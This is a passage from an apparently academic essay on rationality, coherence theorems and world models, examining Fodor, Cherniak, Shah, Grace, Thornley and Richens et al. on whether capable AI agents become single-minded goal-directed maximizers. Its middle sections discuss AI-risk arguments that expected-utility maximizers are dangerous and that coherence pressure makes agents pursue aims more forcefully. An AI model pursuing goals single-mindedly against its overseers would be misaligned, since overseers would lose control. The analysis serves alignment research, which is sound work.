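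On Fodor's account, someone who wants milk has an inner symbol that means that she has milk, and this symbol functions as a desire. Philosophers picture it as a sentence in a "desire box". The same box can hold two sentences that cannot both come true, even if the combination makes no sense to anyone else. The account does require a little rationality, because a symbol counts as a desire only because of what it does, and one that never moved her towards what it describes would not be a desire. But this links each desire to action separately, and does not make the desires fit together.

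Fodor thought that structured symbols help to explain rationality. Suppose someone believes that if John ran then Mary swam, and then learns that John ran. A mechanism that responds only to the form of these two mental sentences can produce the belief that Mary swam, and if the first two beliefs are true, so is the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this "semantic coherence", but it is a property of steps in reasoning, not of preferences. An agent with cyclic preferences can still reason without error. "I prefer A to B", "I prefer B to C" and "I prefer C to A" can all be true of it at once, and they imply a contradiction only if the agent adds the principle that preferences are transitive.

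### How rational a believer has to be

Cherniak agreed with the interpretationists that belief requires some rationality, but denied that it requires anything close to perfect rationality. He began with a story in which Sherlock Holmes wants to find a hidden photograph. Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and his opponent runs to save the photograph. Holmes could predict this because he assumed she would act on her beliefs and desires. If having beliefs required no rationality, she might want the photograph, believe fire was about to destroy it, and do nothing. If it required perfect rationality, a person who was ever careless or forgetful would have no beliefs for Holmes to base predictions on.

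Cherniak concluded that an agent with a given set of beliefs and desires must attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. It must also refrain from enough of the actions that would not satisfy them. Otherwise, a creature that moved at random would eventually qualify as having any beliefs at all.

Cherniak set similar conditions for inference and consistency. Someone who believes that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that she is standing below the dam must be able to draw some of the useful conclusions that follow, but not all of them. She must also remove some of any inconsistencies that arise among her beliefs. No finite creature could do either perfectly, even with the resources of the whole galaxy and all the time until the heat death of the universe. His example was Goldbach's conjecture, which says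 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. People had wanted all their lives to know whether it followed from axioms they accepted, and had failed to find out, but nobody concluded that they did not accept the axioms.

Dennett asked what could fix a lower standard, and Cherniak answered that psychology can. People find some inferences harder than others, and they often fail to connect beliefs that they do not have in mind at the same time. Someone may believe that she is playing the trumpet and that her playing will anger the landlord. It would be very odd for her not to conclude that the landlord will be angry if she has both beliefs in mind, but it is an ordinary lapse if she has not put them together. This feature of memory also explains how preferences can conflict for years, since each comes to mind in a different setting.

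He thought Davidson's claim about transitivity was false, because inconsistent preferences are often the best explanation of what people say and do. He also noticed that Davidson said interpretation requires "a large degree of rationality and consistency", but treated transitivity as though it could never fail.

Cherniak's lower limit is open to doubt because it rests on the assumption that beliefs must be useful for prediction. A realist like Fodor can allow that a creature has beliefs from which nobody could predict anything. Cherniak's upper limit does not depend on that assumption. Humans have beliefs and desires, and no human is perfectly rational, so perfect rationality cannot be a condition of having them.

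An agent can be largely rational and still have no utility function. Suppose an agent compares ten options, which makes 45 pairs, and its preferences follow a single ranking except that it prefers the third option to the first. It agrees with the ranking in 44 of the 45 pairs, and an interpreter who assumed the ranking would almost always predict its choices correctly. But it prefers the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

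Sustained pursuit of a goal also requires some stability over time, which interpretationism does not supply. Davidson pointed out that Ramsey's theory constrains an agent's preferences only at a single moment, and predicts nothing without the assumption that beliefs and values stay the same. An agent that on Monday wants to build a house and on Tuesday wants to demolish it can satisfy every axiom on both days.

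It is also hard to predict behaviour from the argument. Davidson held that to describe what people do as behaviour at all, "we must warp the evidence to fit this frame", meaning the assumption that they are more or less like ourselves. The more freely an interpreter may warp the evidence, the less we can infer from the resulting coherence about what the system will do next. If the interpreter can attribute any apparent cycle in preferences to a slip or a change of mind, a system can count as coherent and still lose money by trading in a cycle with the dealer in holiday packages.

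### Wanting that Ann helps Ben

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans proposed the generality constraint, which holds that anyone who can think that *a* is F, and who has the idea of being G, must also be able to think that *a* is G. The constraint resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity, but Evans offered it as a condition on having thoughts at all, while they offered systematicity as a fact about minds that needs explaining.

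An argument from this constraint to goals also needs the premise that desires have the same generality as thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of systematicity covers any attitude to a proposition, including wanting.

1. To want something is to stand in the desire relation to a representation of it.
2. Whoever can represent that Ann helps Ben can represent that Ben helps Ann.
3. Whoever can stand in the desire relation to the first representation can stand in it to the second.
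4. So whoever can want Ann to help Ben can want Ben to help Ann.

The third premise is the doubtful one, because the desire box need not accept every sentence that the belief box accepts. A planner may be able to represent every arrangement of its blocks but have only one possible goal, fixed by its designer. An animal might likewise recombine what it knows about its surroundings while its basic wants come from a short innate list.

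Where the premise does hold, it increases the number of possible goals. With two people, there are two ways for one to help another, with three there are six, and with four there are twelve. The number of ways to be inconsistent grows much faster. If an agent strictly prefers one outcome in every pair, two outcomes always form a ranking. Six outcomes make 15 pairs and allow 32,768 patterns of preference, of which only 720, about 2%, are free of cycles. For twelve outcomes, the share is about one in 150 billion.

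Words like "not" widen the range again, since anyone who can want Ann to help Ben can then also want her not to. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the negation of a map is not a map, so a creature that thought only in maps might be able to represent a place it wants to reach but unable to represent simply not being there.

All of this concerns what an agent is able to want. Someone who can want Ben to help Ann need not want it, just as someone who can think that dogs walk humans need not believe it. Real agents also do not acquire their preferences at random. Recombinable parts allow an agent to adopt a general rule, such as "the more help Ann gets, the better", which ranks all twelve outcomes without a cycle and extends to anyone who joins the group. An agent that makes considered choices in new situations needs some such rule, because it cannot have stored a preference about outcomes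 it has never imagined. But the agent can use the same parts to state an equally general rule that can produce cycles, such as "prefer whatever wins on two attributes out of three".

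## What theorems about consistent choice show

Maximizing expected utility is the best-known general rule for choosing among outcomes that an agent has never encountered. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects this rule to four axioms of coherent preference, and some writers on AI have used the theorem to argue that advanced systems will pursue goals single-mindedly. Whether the theorem supports that argument depends on what a utility function describes.

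### Choosing as if maximizing utility

An observer can use a utility function as a compact record of an agent's preferences. If the preferences satisfy all four axioms, the observer can work out from ten numbers how the agent ranks any two lotteries over ten outcomes.

The agent need not use those numbers, because other calculations would produce the same choices. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states that an agent that satisfies the axioms behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. Take the agent whose utilities are 0 for winning nothing, 0.6 for €40 and 1 for €100. A second agent could store 1, 3.98 and 10 instead (10 raised to the power of each utility), raise each number to the power of its probability, and multiply the results. An even chance of €100 or nothing then scores 3.16, less than the 3.98 for a certain €40. The two agents rank every pair of lotteries the same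 way, although the first adds probability-weighted utilities and the second multiplies.

A third agent could assign penalties and choose the option with the lowest expected penalty. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite a related result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, showing that even an observer who favours simple explanations can't use behaviour alone to rule out that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. Those preferences would then have to differ from the ones their behaviour suggests.

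The as-if reading suits the period when the theorem appeared. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* followed a movement in philosophy and psychology that rejected claims about inner states if no observation could test them. Philosophers still disagree about how to read such theorems. *Realism and representations in decision theory* contrasts two views, both compatible with the theorem. Constructivists hold that a function represents an agent's preferences because of the pattern those preferences form. For realists, the function stands for something in the agent's mind that helps to cause the preferences.

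The theorem therefore gives no reason to infer systematic representation from coherent preferences. An observer can describe the agent's choices compactly with ten numbers, but the agent may produce those choices in a much clumsier way.

### A utility function for anything a system does

Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who wrote *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, argued that coherence does not imply goal-directedness either. He was responding to roughly the following argument.

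1. An agent that does not maximize expected utility follows a strategy that some other strategy beats.
2. An AI much more intelligent than people will not make mistakes of this kind that people can notice, since it could notice them too.
3. So it will look to people like an expected utility maximizer.
4. Expected utility maximizers are dangerous unless their utility function is exactly right.

Shah's objection is that the third step excludes no behaviour at all, so the fourth cannot follow from it. A utility function may assign numbers to whole histories of the world, including everything the agent has done. For any system, let

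*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The system earns 1 at every step, and any other way of behaving earns less.

Suppose a robot twitches left, then right, then left, regardless of its surroundings, and a utility function gives one point for each twitch that matches this pattern. Of the eight possible sequences of three twitches, only left-right-left earns three points, so the robot maximizes its utility. If actions affect how long the robot lasts, the function must also give nothing for any step after the first departure from the pattern. Otherwise, if the third twitch would break the robot, it could earn more by skipping that twitch and performing the later ones correctly.

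The same construction works for a robot that always takes the option labeled "A" and for one whose motors follow a random number generator, though neither seems to be aiming at anything. Such agents could still be intelligent. Shah imagined one that could predict the consequences of its actions very accurately but never used the predictions when it acted.

The theorem still has content, because its axioms mostly constrain choices between lotteries, but an observer who watches a single history sees no such choices. Without chance, the axioms require little more than that preferences form a ranking, and no behaviour can violate even that requirement if preferences can depend on every detail of a history. Nobody faces exactly the same choice twice, because the second occasion comes later. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller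 who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. This is not a money pump, because she wanted to visit Paris and come home. The holiday agent could likewise have wanted to swap x for y, y for z and z for x.

Restricting what counts as an outcome gives the theorem more content. If only the agent's final holdings count, and more money is better, the holiday agent has simply lost €30. But the axioms do not supply this restriction, and it excludes some ordinary preferences. For example, a person who wants to keep a promise cares about past events as well as the current state. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise object that rewards based only on the current state cannot express preferences that extend over time. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) concedes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if it applies to histories of actions.

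Shah still thought people would probably build goal-directed systems, but for reasons involving people and training rather than the theorem. He also expected that an agent that explicitly represents its utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function someone can write down has to be fairly simple. Some defenders of the original argument reply that it only ever claimed that if a system has goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. Shah's objection does not refute this version, which assumes that the system has goals.

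### The pressure to become coherent

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, accepts that a coherent system need not be goal-directed. Her first reply is that logical possibility is the wrong test, because a consideration can make some kinds of behaviour much more likely without ruling out any other kind.

Her second reply is that coherence depends on the preferences a system actually has, so a system is not coherent merely because some utility function fits its behaviour. She imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. The other couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

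Grace applies this to an assistant that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then saves $1 by accepting evening-only access. The user now pays $6 and cannot attend the classes. If the assistant wants the user to have a good membership and to keep money, but weighs these aims differently each time it compares two offers, it is wasting something it values and has a reason to change. An observer could instead say that the assistant wanted this exact sequence of purchases.

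Grace describes three ways this pressure can work. The agent may correct its own preferences, its makers may correct or replace it, or more coherent competitors may outperform it. She expects the corrected agent to resemble the old one. If an agent sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, it will more likely settle on twelve than develop a desire for one intricate sequence of trades. It will also waste less. A company that goes through three chief executives with different aims spends much of its effort undoing earlier policies, and would make more progress toward almost any goal if it kept one chief executive. So greater coherence should usually make an agent pursue its aims more forcefully.

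Grace does not know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. For example, many people still violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. She is also unsure whether a truly incoherent agent should want to reform by its own lights. The argument may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences, such as the twitching robot, if its twitching frustrates nothing inside it.

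Her argument needs a realist view of preferences, on which a system's preferences can differ from those its behaviour suggests. It also needs facts about how the system came to exist. Levine names two: competition removes agents that pay to trade in circles, and reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, scores a system's actions with a numerical reward. But he adds that a trained system often does not adopt the reward as its own aim. *Absolutist AI* (2023) points out that coherence arguments assume a reward that responds only to the value of outcomes. A developer could instead train a system to observe absolute prohibitions, and that training would not push it towards maximizing expected value. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also doubts that optimization eliminates every agent that does not maximize expected utility. Grace's reply therefore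 makes a tendency towards coherence plausible, but the strength of that tendency depends on the training.

Ronny Fernandez agreed with Shah that some utility function fits any behaviour, but thought the important question was when such a function is worth using. He proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as an expected utility maximizer. A program that predicts the twitching robot can print "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and then chose the action with the highest utility would be longer and no more accurate. For a chess program, the shorter predictor is the one that treats it as a utility maximizer. Orseau and colleagues similarly noted that a goal describes AlphaGo's network more briefly than its weights do.

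The proposal also handles one of the cases that Rajcic and Søgaard use against behavioural definitions of goal-directedness. A stone that cannot move behaves exactly as it would if it craved cheese and could not reach it, so a definition that requires only optimal behaviour may attribute the craving to the stone. The proposal avoids this because "it stays where it is" predicts the same behaviour in fewer words than a description that includes the craving.

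Fernandez also allowed a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to someone if modelling it as goal-directed is the best that person can do. Shah objected that many people understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things, yet have no reason to fear a takeover. Fernandez answered that a mouse has goals too, and that danger depends on how powerfully a system pursues its goals. Even if that is right, his proposal offers a way to recognize goal-directed systems but does not show that coherence produces them.

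### Preferences with gaps

Grace's argument assumes that an incoherent agent loses something it cares about. Cyclic preferences can cause such a loss, as in the example of the dealer in holiday packages, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that anyone has proved the same for every violation of the axioms. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examines the results that writers on AI cite for the claim that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in one respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other.

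None of the cited theorems has this conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, like later ones by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, links axioms to a utility function and has nothing to do with losses. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

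Thornley thinks completeness is the axiom an agent can most easily do without. An agent that faces two options has to do something, but it can still lack a preference between them in two ways. One is indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. The other is what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. For example, someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar.

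A dealer can try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg, and the dealer offers to trade it for the album. The agent does not prefer the egg to the album, so it may accept. The dealer then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and one dollar. The agent does not prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so it may accept again, which leaves it with the original egg and one dollar less.

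However, its preferences don't require it to make both trades. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy and has given up the egg will refuse to buy it back. Thornley shows that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The holiday agent's strict preferences aren't transitive, so this guarantee doesn't cover it. But the money pumps for the other axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* assume completeness, so Thornley doubts that they apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

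What the policy permits depends on what the agent held earlier, so the policy does not fill the gap in the agent's preferences. An agent that gave up the egg for the album must now treat the album as better than the egg minus a dollar. But an agent with the same preferences that started with the album may trade it for the egg minus a dollar. No single utility function over final holdings fits both agents, because the first willingly trades the egg for the album, the second willingly trades the album for the egg minus a dollar, and both prefer the egg to the egg minus a dollar.

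Shah's claim that any behaviour maximizes some utility function is compatible with Thornley's claim that an agent with gaps in its preferences cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility. Shah starts from behaviour and counts whole histories as outcomes, so his construction would still supply a utility function over histories for such an agent. Thornley starts from the preferences an agent has over a given set of outcomes.

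Economists have long had similar doubts about completeness. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) traces them to Robert Aumann and describes the usual alternative, which is to represent an agent by a set of utility functions. In the simplest version, the agent prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks it higher. But the agent must then sometimes prefer a gamble to the status quo even though it prefers none of the gamble's possible results to the status quo. Suppose one function counts apples and the other counts oranges, and a coin toss will bring the agent either three apples for one orange or three oranges for one apple. The agent prefers neither exchange to no exchange, because each leaves it with less of one fruit. On average, though, the toss brings one more apple and one more orange, so both functions rank it above no exchange.

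Gaps in preferences are also easy to overlook. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that developers usually collect data on human preferences by making people pick one of two answers, without letting them say that the answers are incomparable. Because people have to choose every time, their choices cannot show that their preferences are complete.

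### Reasoning that only adds

Even if outside pressure does not guarantee coherence, an agent might still become coherent by reasoning well. *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2018) gives a precise answer to whether this can happen for one kind of reasoning, described by the philosopher John Broome, in which a person forms new attitudes from existing ones by following rules. For example, if she intends to swim and believes that swimming requires undressing, she comes to intend to undress.

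The model represents a mind as a set of attitudes, such as beliefs, intentions and preferences, and reasoning as applying rules to that set. Each rule has premises and a conclusion, and if the set contains all the premises, the rule adds the conclusion. Reasoning stops when no rule can add anything more. Dietrich and colleagues ask whether the resulting set can satisfy three kinds of requirement.

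- **Closedness.** Anyone who has certain attitudes must also have a certain further one. Transitivity is an example.
- **Consistency.** Nobody may have all of certain attitudes at once. For example, nobody may prefer x to y and also y to x.
- **Completeness.** Everyone must have at least one of certain attitudes. The completeness axiom is an example.

A set of rules achieves a requirement if a reasoner always satisfies the requirement after reasoning with them, whatever attitudes she starts with. Good rules should also preserve consistency, meaning that if a fully rational mind could hold all the attitudes she starts with, it could also hold all those she ends with.

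The first theorem shows that, for any theory of what rationality requires, some set of rules achieves all its closedness requirements and preserves consistency. The proof supplies one rule for each requirement. Any fully rational mind that contains the reasoner's starting attitudes also contains every conclusion the rules add, so if such a mind is possible, the additions cannot introduce a conflict.

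The second theorem is that no set of rules achieves any consistency requirement. The proof is that a reasoner may start with all the attitudes that the requirement forbids her to combine. Reasoning only adds attitudes, so she still has them all at the end.

An agent that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x shows how the two theorems fit together. From the first two preferences, the transitivity rule adds a preference for x over z, while the agent keeps its preference for z over x. The rule also adds preferences for y over x and z over y. It then combines x over y with y over x to add a preference for x over itself. When the rule has nothing left to add, the agent has all nine possible preferences among the three options. These preferences satisfy the transitivity requirement, but no utility function represents them.

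Completeness is also hard to achieve with rules that preserve consistency. The rule "always come to prefer x to y", for example, ensures a preference between x and y whatever else the agent thinks, but it creates a cycle if the agent already prefers y to z and z to x. More generally, the third theorem shows that no set of rules that preserves consistency can achieve a completeness requirement if each attitude that would satisfy the requirement conflicts with some otherwise consistent set of attitudes. Almost all attitudes conflict with some such set in any plausible theory of rationality.

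A fourth theorem extends this result to requirements that apply only under certain conditions, including one that connects preference with action. In an old story, a donkey stands exactly halfway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it cannot choose. If one rule leads the donkey to intend to go left and another leads it to intend to go right, following both gives it conflicting intentions, and reasoning cannot remove either. So an agent may know exactly what it likes best and still need something other than this kind of reasoning to decide what to do.

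These negative results depend on Broome's view that people cannot reason from or to the absence of an attitude. A programmer can easily write rules that do both, by checking whether an entry is missing or deleting one that conflicts with another. Dietrich and colleagues think reasoning can indirectly help people lose attitudes too. A person may come to reject the grounds for a belief through reasoning, after which the belief fades, or a new conscious belief may displace an old unconscious one. But in these cases, some process other than drawing conclusions removes the attitude.

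This is a serious obstacle to the step from systematicity to coherence. An agent with structured representations can apply one general transitivity rule to any options it can think of. If its preferences contain a cycle, applying the rule spreads the conflict to more preferences, as it did from three to nine. To become coherent, the agent must also detect conflicts and give something up. The ability to recombine thoughts does not include a tendency to do that.

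The first theorem does not support the reverse step either. Its proof works even if every attitude is an unstructured label, because each requirement has its own rule. For ten options, transitivity of strict preference would take 720 such rules, one for each ordered triple of different options. An agent that represents preferences in recombinable parts could replace them all with one rule, but an agent can have transitive preferences without representing them that way.

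## What the ability to reach many goals implies about internal models

We can learn little about how an agent represents the world from the consistency of its choices, but more from its success at a wide range of goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, an outsider can work out from its choices how its surroundings respond to its actions. This theorem and its extensions are the strongest formal links yet between pursuing goals and having information about the world.

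Richens and colleagues argue that the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, doesn't show that a good controller must be a model of the system it controls, although people usually cite it for that claim. They say it shows only, under strong assumptions, that the controller responds to each state in a fixed way. A controller that does the same thing in every state meets this condition without having any information about its surroundings.

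### Environments, goals and failure rates

The new theorem covers environments with finitely many states, in which the agent always knows the current state and has at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability *P*, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of all these probabilities with a known limit on its error.

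The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. These combine into sequences, which require the agent to meet several sub-goals in order, and either-or goals, which require it to complete at least one of several sequences. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For example, if a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which involves six sub-goals, or alert an engineer, which involves one, its goal has depth 6.

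A goal-conditioned agent takes a goal and what has happened so far as inputs, and returns an action. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, it achieves every goal up to depth *n* at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would. If the best possible robot could repair the machine or alert the engineer only half the time, a robot with this δ would succeed at least 45% of the time.

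### What either-or goals reveal

Theorem 1 is that the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, determines an estimate of each probability *P* with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

To see how the proof works, suppose that a robot pushes a door that sticks, and that each push opens it with probability 0.7. An experimenter wants to learn this number from the robot's choices. She gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

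- press a blue button, then push the door five times and open it at most *k* times;
- press a red button, then push the door five times and open it more than *k* times.

Pressing a button commits the robot to one of these outcomes, and nothing it does later can change the odds. A capable robot therefore presses the button for the more likely outcome.

The experimenter repeats the offer with different values of *k*. When *k* is 3, the door has a 53% chance of opening more than three times, so the robot presses red. When *k* is 4, the door has an 83% chance of opening at most four times, so the robot presses blue. The robot switches to blue at four openings out of five, which gives an estimate of 0.8. The experimenter only needs to know which button the robot would press each time, so the robot never has to push the door.

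A less reliable robot blurs the switching point. With a failure rate of 0.1 it must still press red when *k* is 3, but with a failure rate of 0.2 it could already press blue, and the estimate would drop to 0.6. The estimate is also coarse because there are only five pushes. Even a perfect robot would switch at four for any probability between about 0.69 and 0.87. More pushes give a finer estimate, but they also make the goal deeper, since each push adds two sub-goals and the button adds one. For a door that opens half the time, the theorem gives these limits:

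| Goal depth *n* | Pushes | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The agent in the last column may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one. Its error limit at depth 11 is useless, because no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be wrong by more than 0.5. At depth 501, even this agent reveals a fairly accurate model.

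Rare events are an exception. If a push opens the door only 1% of the time, the limit on the estimate's error at depth 51 with a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.02, so an estimate of zero is within the limit. The agent can be competent at that depth without knowing that a push ever opens the door.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Theorem 2 concerns agents that are competent only at goals for the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices place no limits on any of the probabilities, because it only has to pick the action most likely to reach the target. Any choices it makes would also be optimal in a world where every action had the same effects, and where a given probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The information in Theorem 1 therefore comes from goals with several steps.

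Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices alone. For agents with 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents with 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because they had seen too little of the environment to learn it well. The agents failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked.

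However, these agents were designed to build an explicit world model from experience and use it to plan. The experiment shows that the procedure, which had no access to these models, can recover a model that an agent already has. A harder test would use agents trained without an explicit model, such as the networks in which other researchers have found signs of planning.

### Random choices and hidden states

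Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never acts at random and always knows which state it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions. An agent that chooses a button by tossing a coin does at least half as well as the best possible agent on every offer, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. The new theorem therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. Its guarantees are also weaker. For a door that opens half the time and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest error at depth 501 is about 0.05 instead of 0.03.

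The result for hidden states is odd, as Cifuentes acknowledges. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states. A robot that can't see the door can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough. Only its first action requires any knowledge, because it has to choose the button for the more likely outcome. It may achieve the goal without noticing. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that couldn't tell any states apart could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

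*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) tests agents with bets on what they will observe and requires them to do well only on average. If two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, an agent that bets well on both must remember which history it has been through. What it must know depends on the bets. An agent that only has to bet on the more likely outcome can treat a 60% chance and a 90% chance alike, but it has to tell them apart if it must also choose between that outcome and lotteries with various known odds.

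### Competence in some places and not others

Richens and colleagues stress that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate world model if that rate holds for deep enough goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that real agents are not so uniformly competent. They prove that if an agent is not optimal and acts only on the current state and goal, without remembering earlier steps, then no fixed limit below 1 on its failure rate can hold for goals of every depth. Small shortfalls can compound. For example, an agent that does 99% as well as possible at one task does less than 1% as well as possible at a goal that requires succeeding at that task 500 times in a row.

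This does not contradict Theorem 1, which applies to any agent that is competent up to a particular depth. But it makes the poor agent with the accurate model less realistic, since its failure rate is likely to rise as goals get deeper.

Lu and colleagues propose checking an agent's knowledge of each action and outcome separately. In a maze with 625 cells, they put a key and a door where the agent had passed the check, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. The check only works if the tester already knows the true probabilities or has good estimates of them.

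They also show that without such a check, an observer who assumes an agent is competent may attribute a false picture of the world to it. Even if the agent does badly at a set of goals, the observer can always invent a world in which the same behaviour would be competent. Shah's utility functions can likewise make almost any behaviour look sensible.

### A world model without reusable parts

The theorem in *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) shows that the policy carries certain information. As Richens and colleagues point out, it does not show that the agent uses this information to plan, so "contain" describes the theorem better than the "need" in the proceedings title. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes a related distinction, arguing against including world models in the definition of reasoning because that would confuse the information a system has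 with the computation it performs.

The theorem also doesn't show that the information has a compositional form. An engineer who knew all the probabilities could meet the proof's requirements with a lookup table. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. With 250 attempts at each, the proof uses about 500,000 either-or goals. The table would list a first move for each goal, and 20 short tables of moves, one per state, would take the agent back to that state. An outsider could extract an accurate world model from the 500,000 entries, even though each entry would be an unstructured label for a whole goal, like the robot arm's entries for whole objects.

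A lookup table could not cover every goal up to a large depth, because the number of goals grows too fast with depth. An agent that was competent at all of them would handle new combinations of familiar sub-goals, which is behavioural systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument would then give a reason to think its representations were systematic too. But this competence is a premise of the theorem, so the theorem can't explain where it comes from. The experimenter also supplies the goals, in a formal language whose expressions already combine by rule.

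The theorem also treats each state as a single item. "Red key in the left room" and "red key in the right room" might be states 7 and 12, and the recovered model would be a list of probabilities for moving between numbered states. That list would be the same whether or not the agent had a reusable representation of the key.

Nayebi's results also leave open how an agent represents information. Two agents that bet well and remember nothing unnecessary must draw the same distinctions between histories, but one agent's code for them may be a complete relabelling of the other's. Nayebi derives a kind of modularity for tests that come in separate blocks, but it concerns which information the agent's memory preserves, not how it is encoded.

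### Brooks's robots

In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described mobile robots made of independent parts, each of which connected perception directly to action. The parts interacted mostly through the world rather than directly, and the robots operated unsupervised in ordinary offices. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to this view and conclude that an agent must learn a world model to reach a wide range of distant goals.

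Brooks's robots carried out built-in activities and did not have to reach whatever goals an experimenter might specify, so they are not counterexamples to the theorem. The theorem also doesn't rule out using his design for more general agents. If a robot built this way became competent at enough goals, its behaviour as a whole would reveal a world model, even if none of its parts held a description of the office.

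Whether that would count as representation depends partly on how the word is defined. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that "world model" has no settled meaning and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a later remark by Brooks that critics often took him to advocate no representation at all. It also quotes his description of the objective model that traditional AI expected, in which the system identifies separate things and tracks them over time. A general agent in the sense of Theorem 1 need not have such a model, but the theorem does count against a stronger reading of Brooks, that an agent could reach many distant goals without having to learn how the world responds to its actions.

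### Being able to reach any goal and having one

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent is competent, but it assumes none of the axioms of rational preference. Richens and colleagues contrast it with Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives a utility function and a set of beliefs from consistent preferences. Those beliefs may have nothing to do with the real environment.

An agent can meet the conditions of Theorem 1 and still choose in a cycle. Suppose three methods of repairing a machine work 50%, 49% and 48% of the time, and the agent chooses between two at a time. A failure rate of 0.1 allows it to choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, because 48% is more than nine-tenths of 50%.

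A perfect agent would not do this, since it always maximizes the chance of achieving the goal it receives. It has a utility function for each goal but does not rank the goals. The traveller with cyclic preferences among Rome, Paris and London could use such an agent to plan her journey to whichever city she chose, but its accurate model of the railways would not remove the cycle in her preferences.

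Similarly, a satellite navigation system can find a route to any address, but only after someone enters it. Zhu's general description of a generalist agent also assumes that someone provides the task. Being able to pursue any given goal is therefore different from having a goal that persists regardless of what anyone asks for.

An engineer could give a goal-conditioned agent a lasting goal by fixing its goal input, for example to "be at the charger". The agent would then pursue that outcome in all circumstances. Neither adding nor removing the goal would change the agent's knowledge of the world, and some proposals for safer AI aim for a world model without goals.

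An outsider can learn less from an agent's choices when its goal is fixed. The grid robot that always heads for the top right corner reveals one useful move for each cell, but not where the other moves would lead. Its goal is coherent, but "eventually reach the corner" has a depth of only 1, and Theorem 1 applies only to agents that are competent at deeper goals. An agent can therefore pursue a single goal with perfect consistency and need very little of a world model.

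## Evidence from animals and humans

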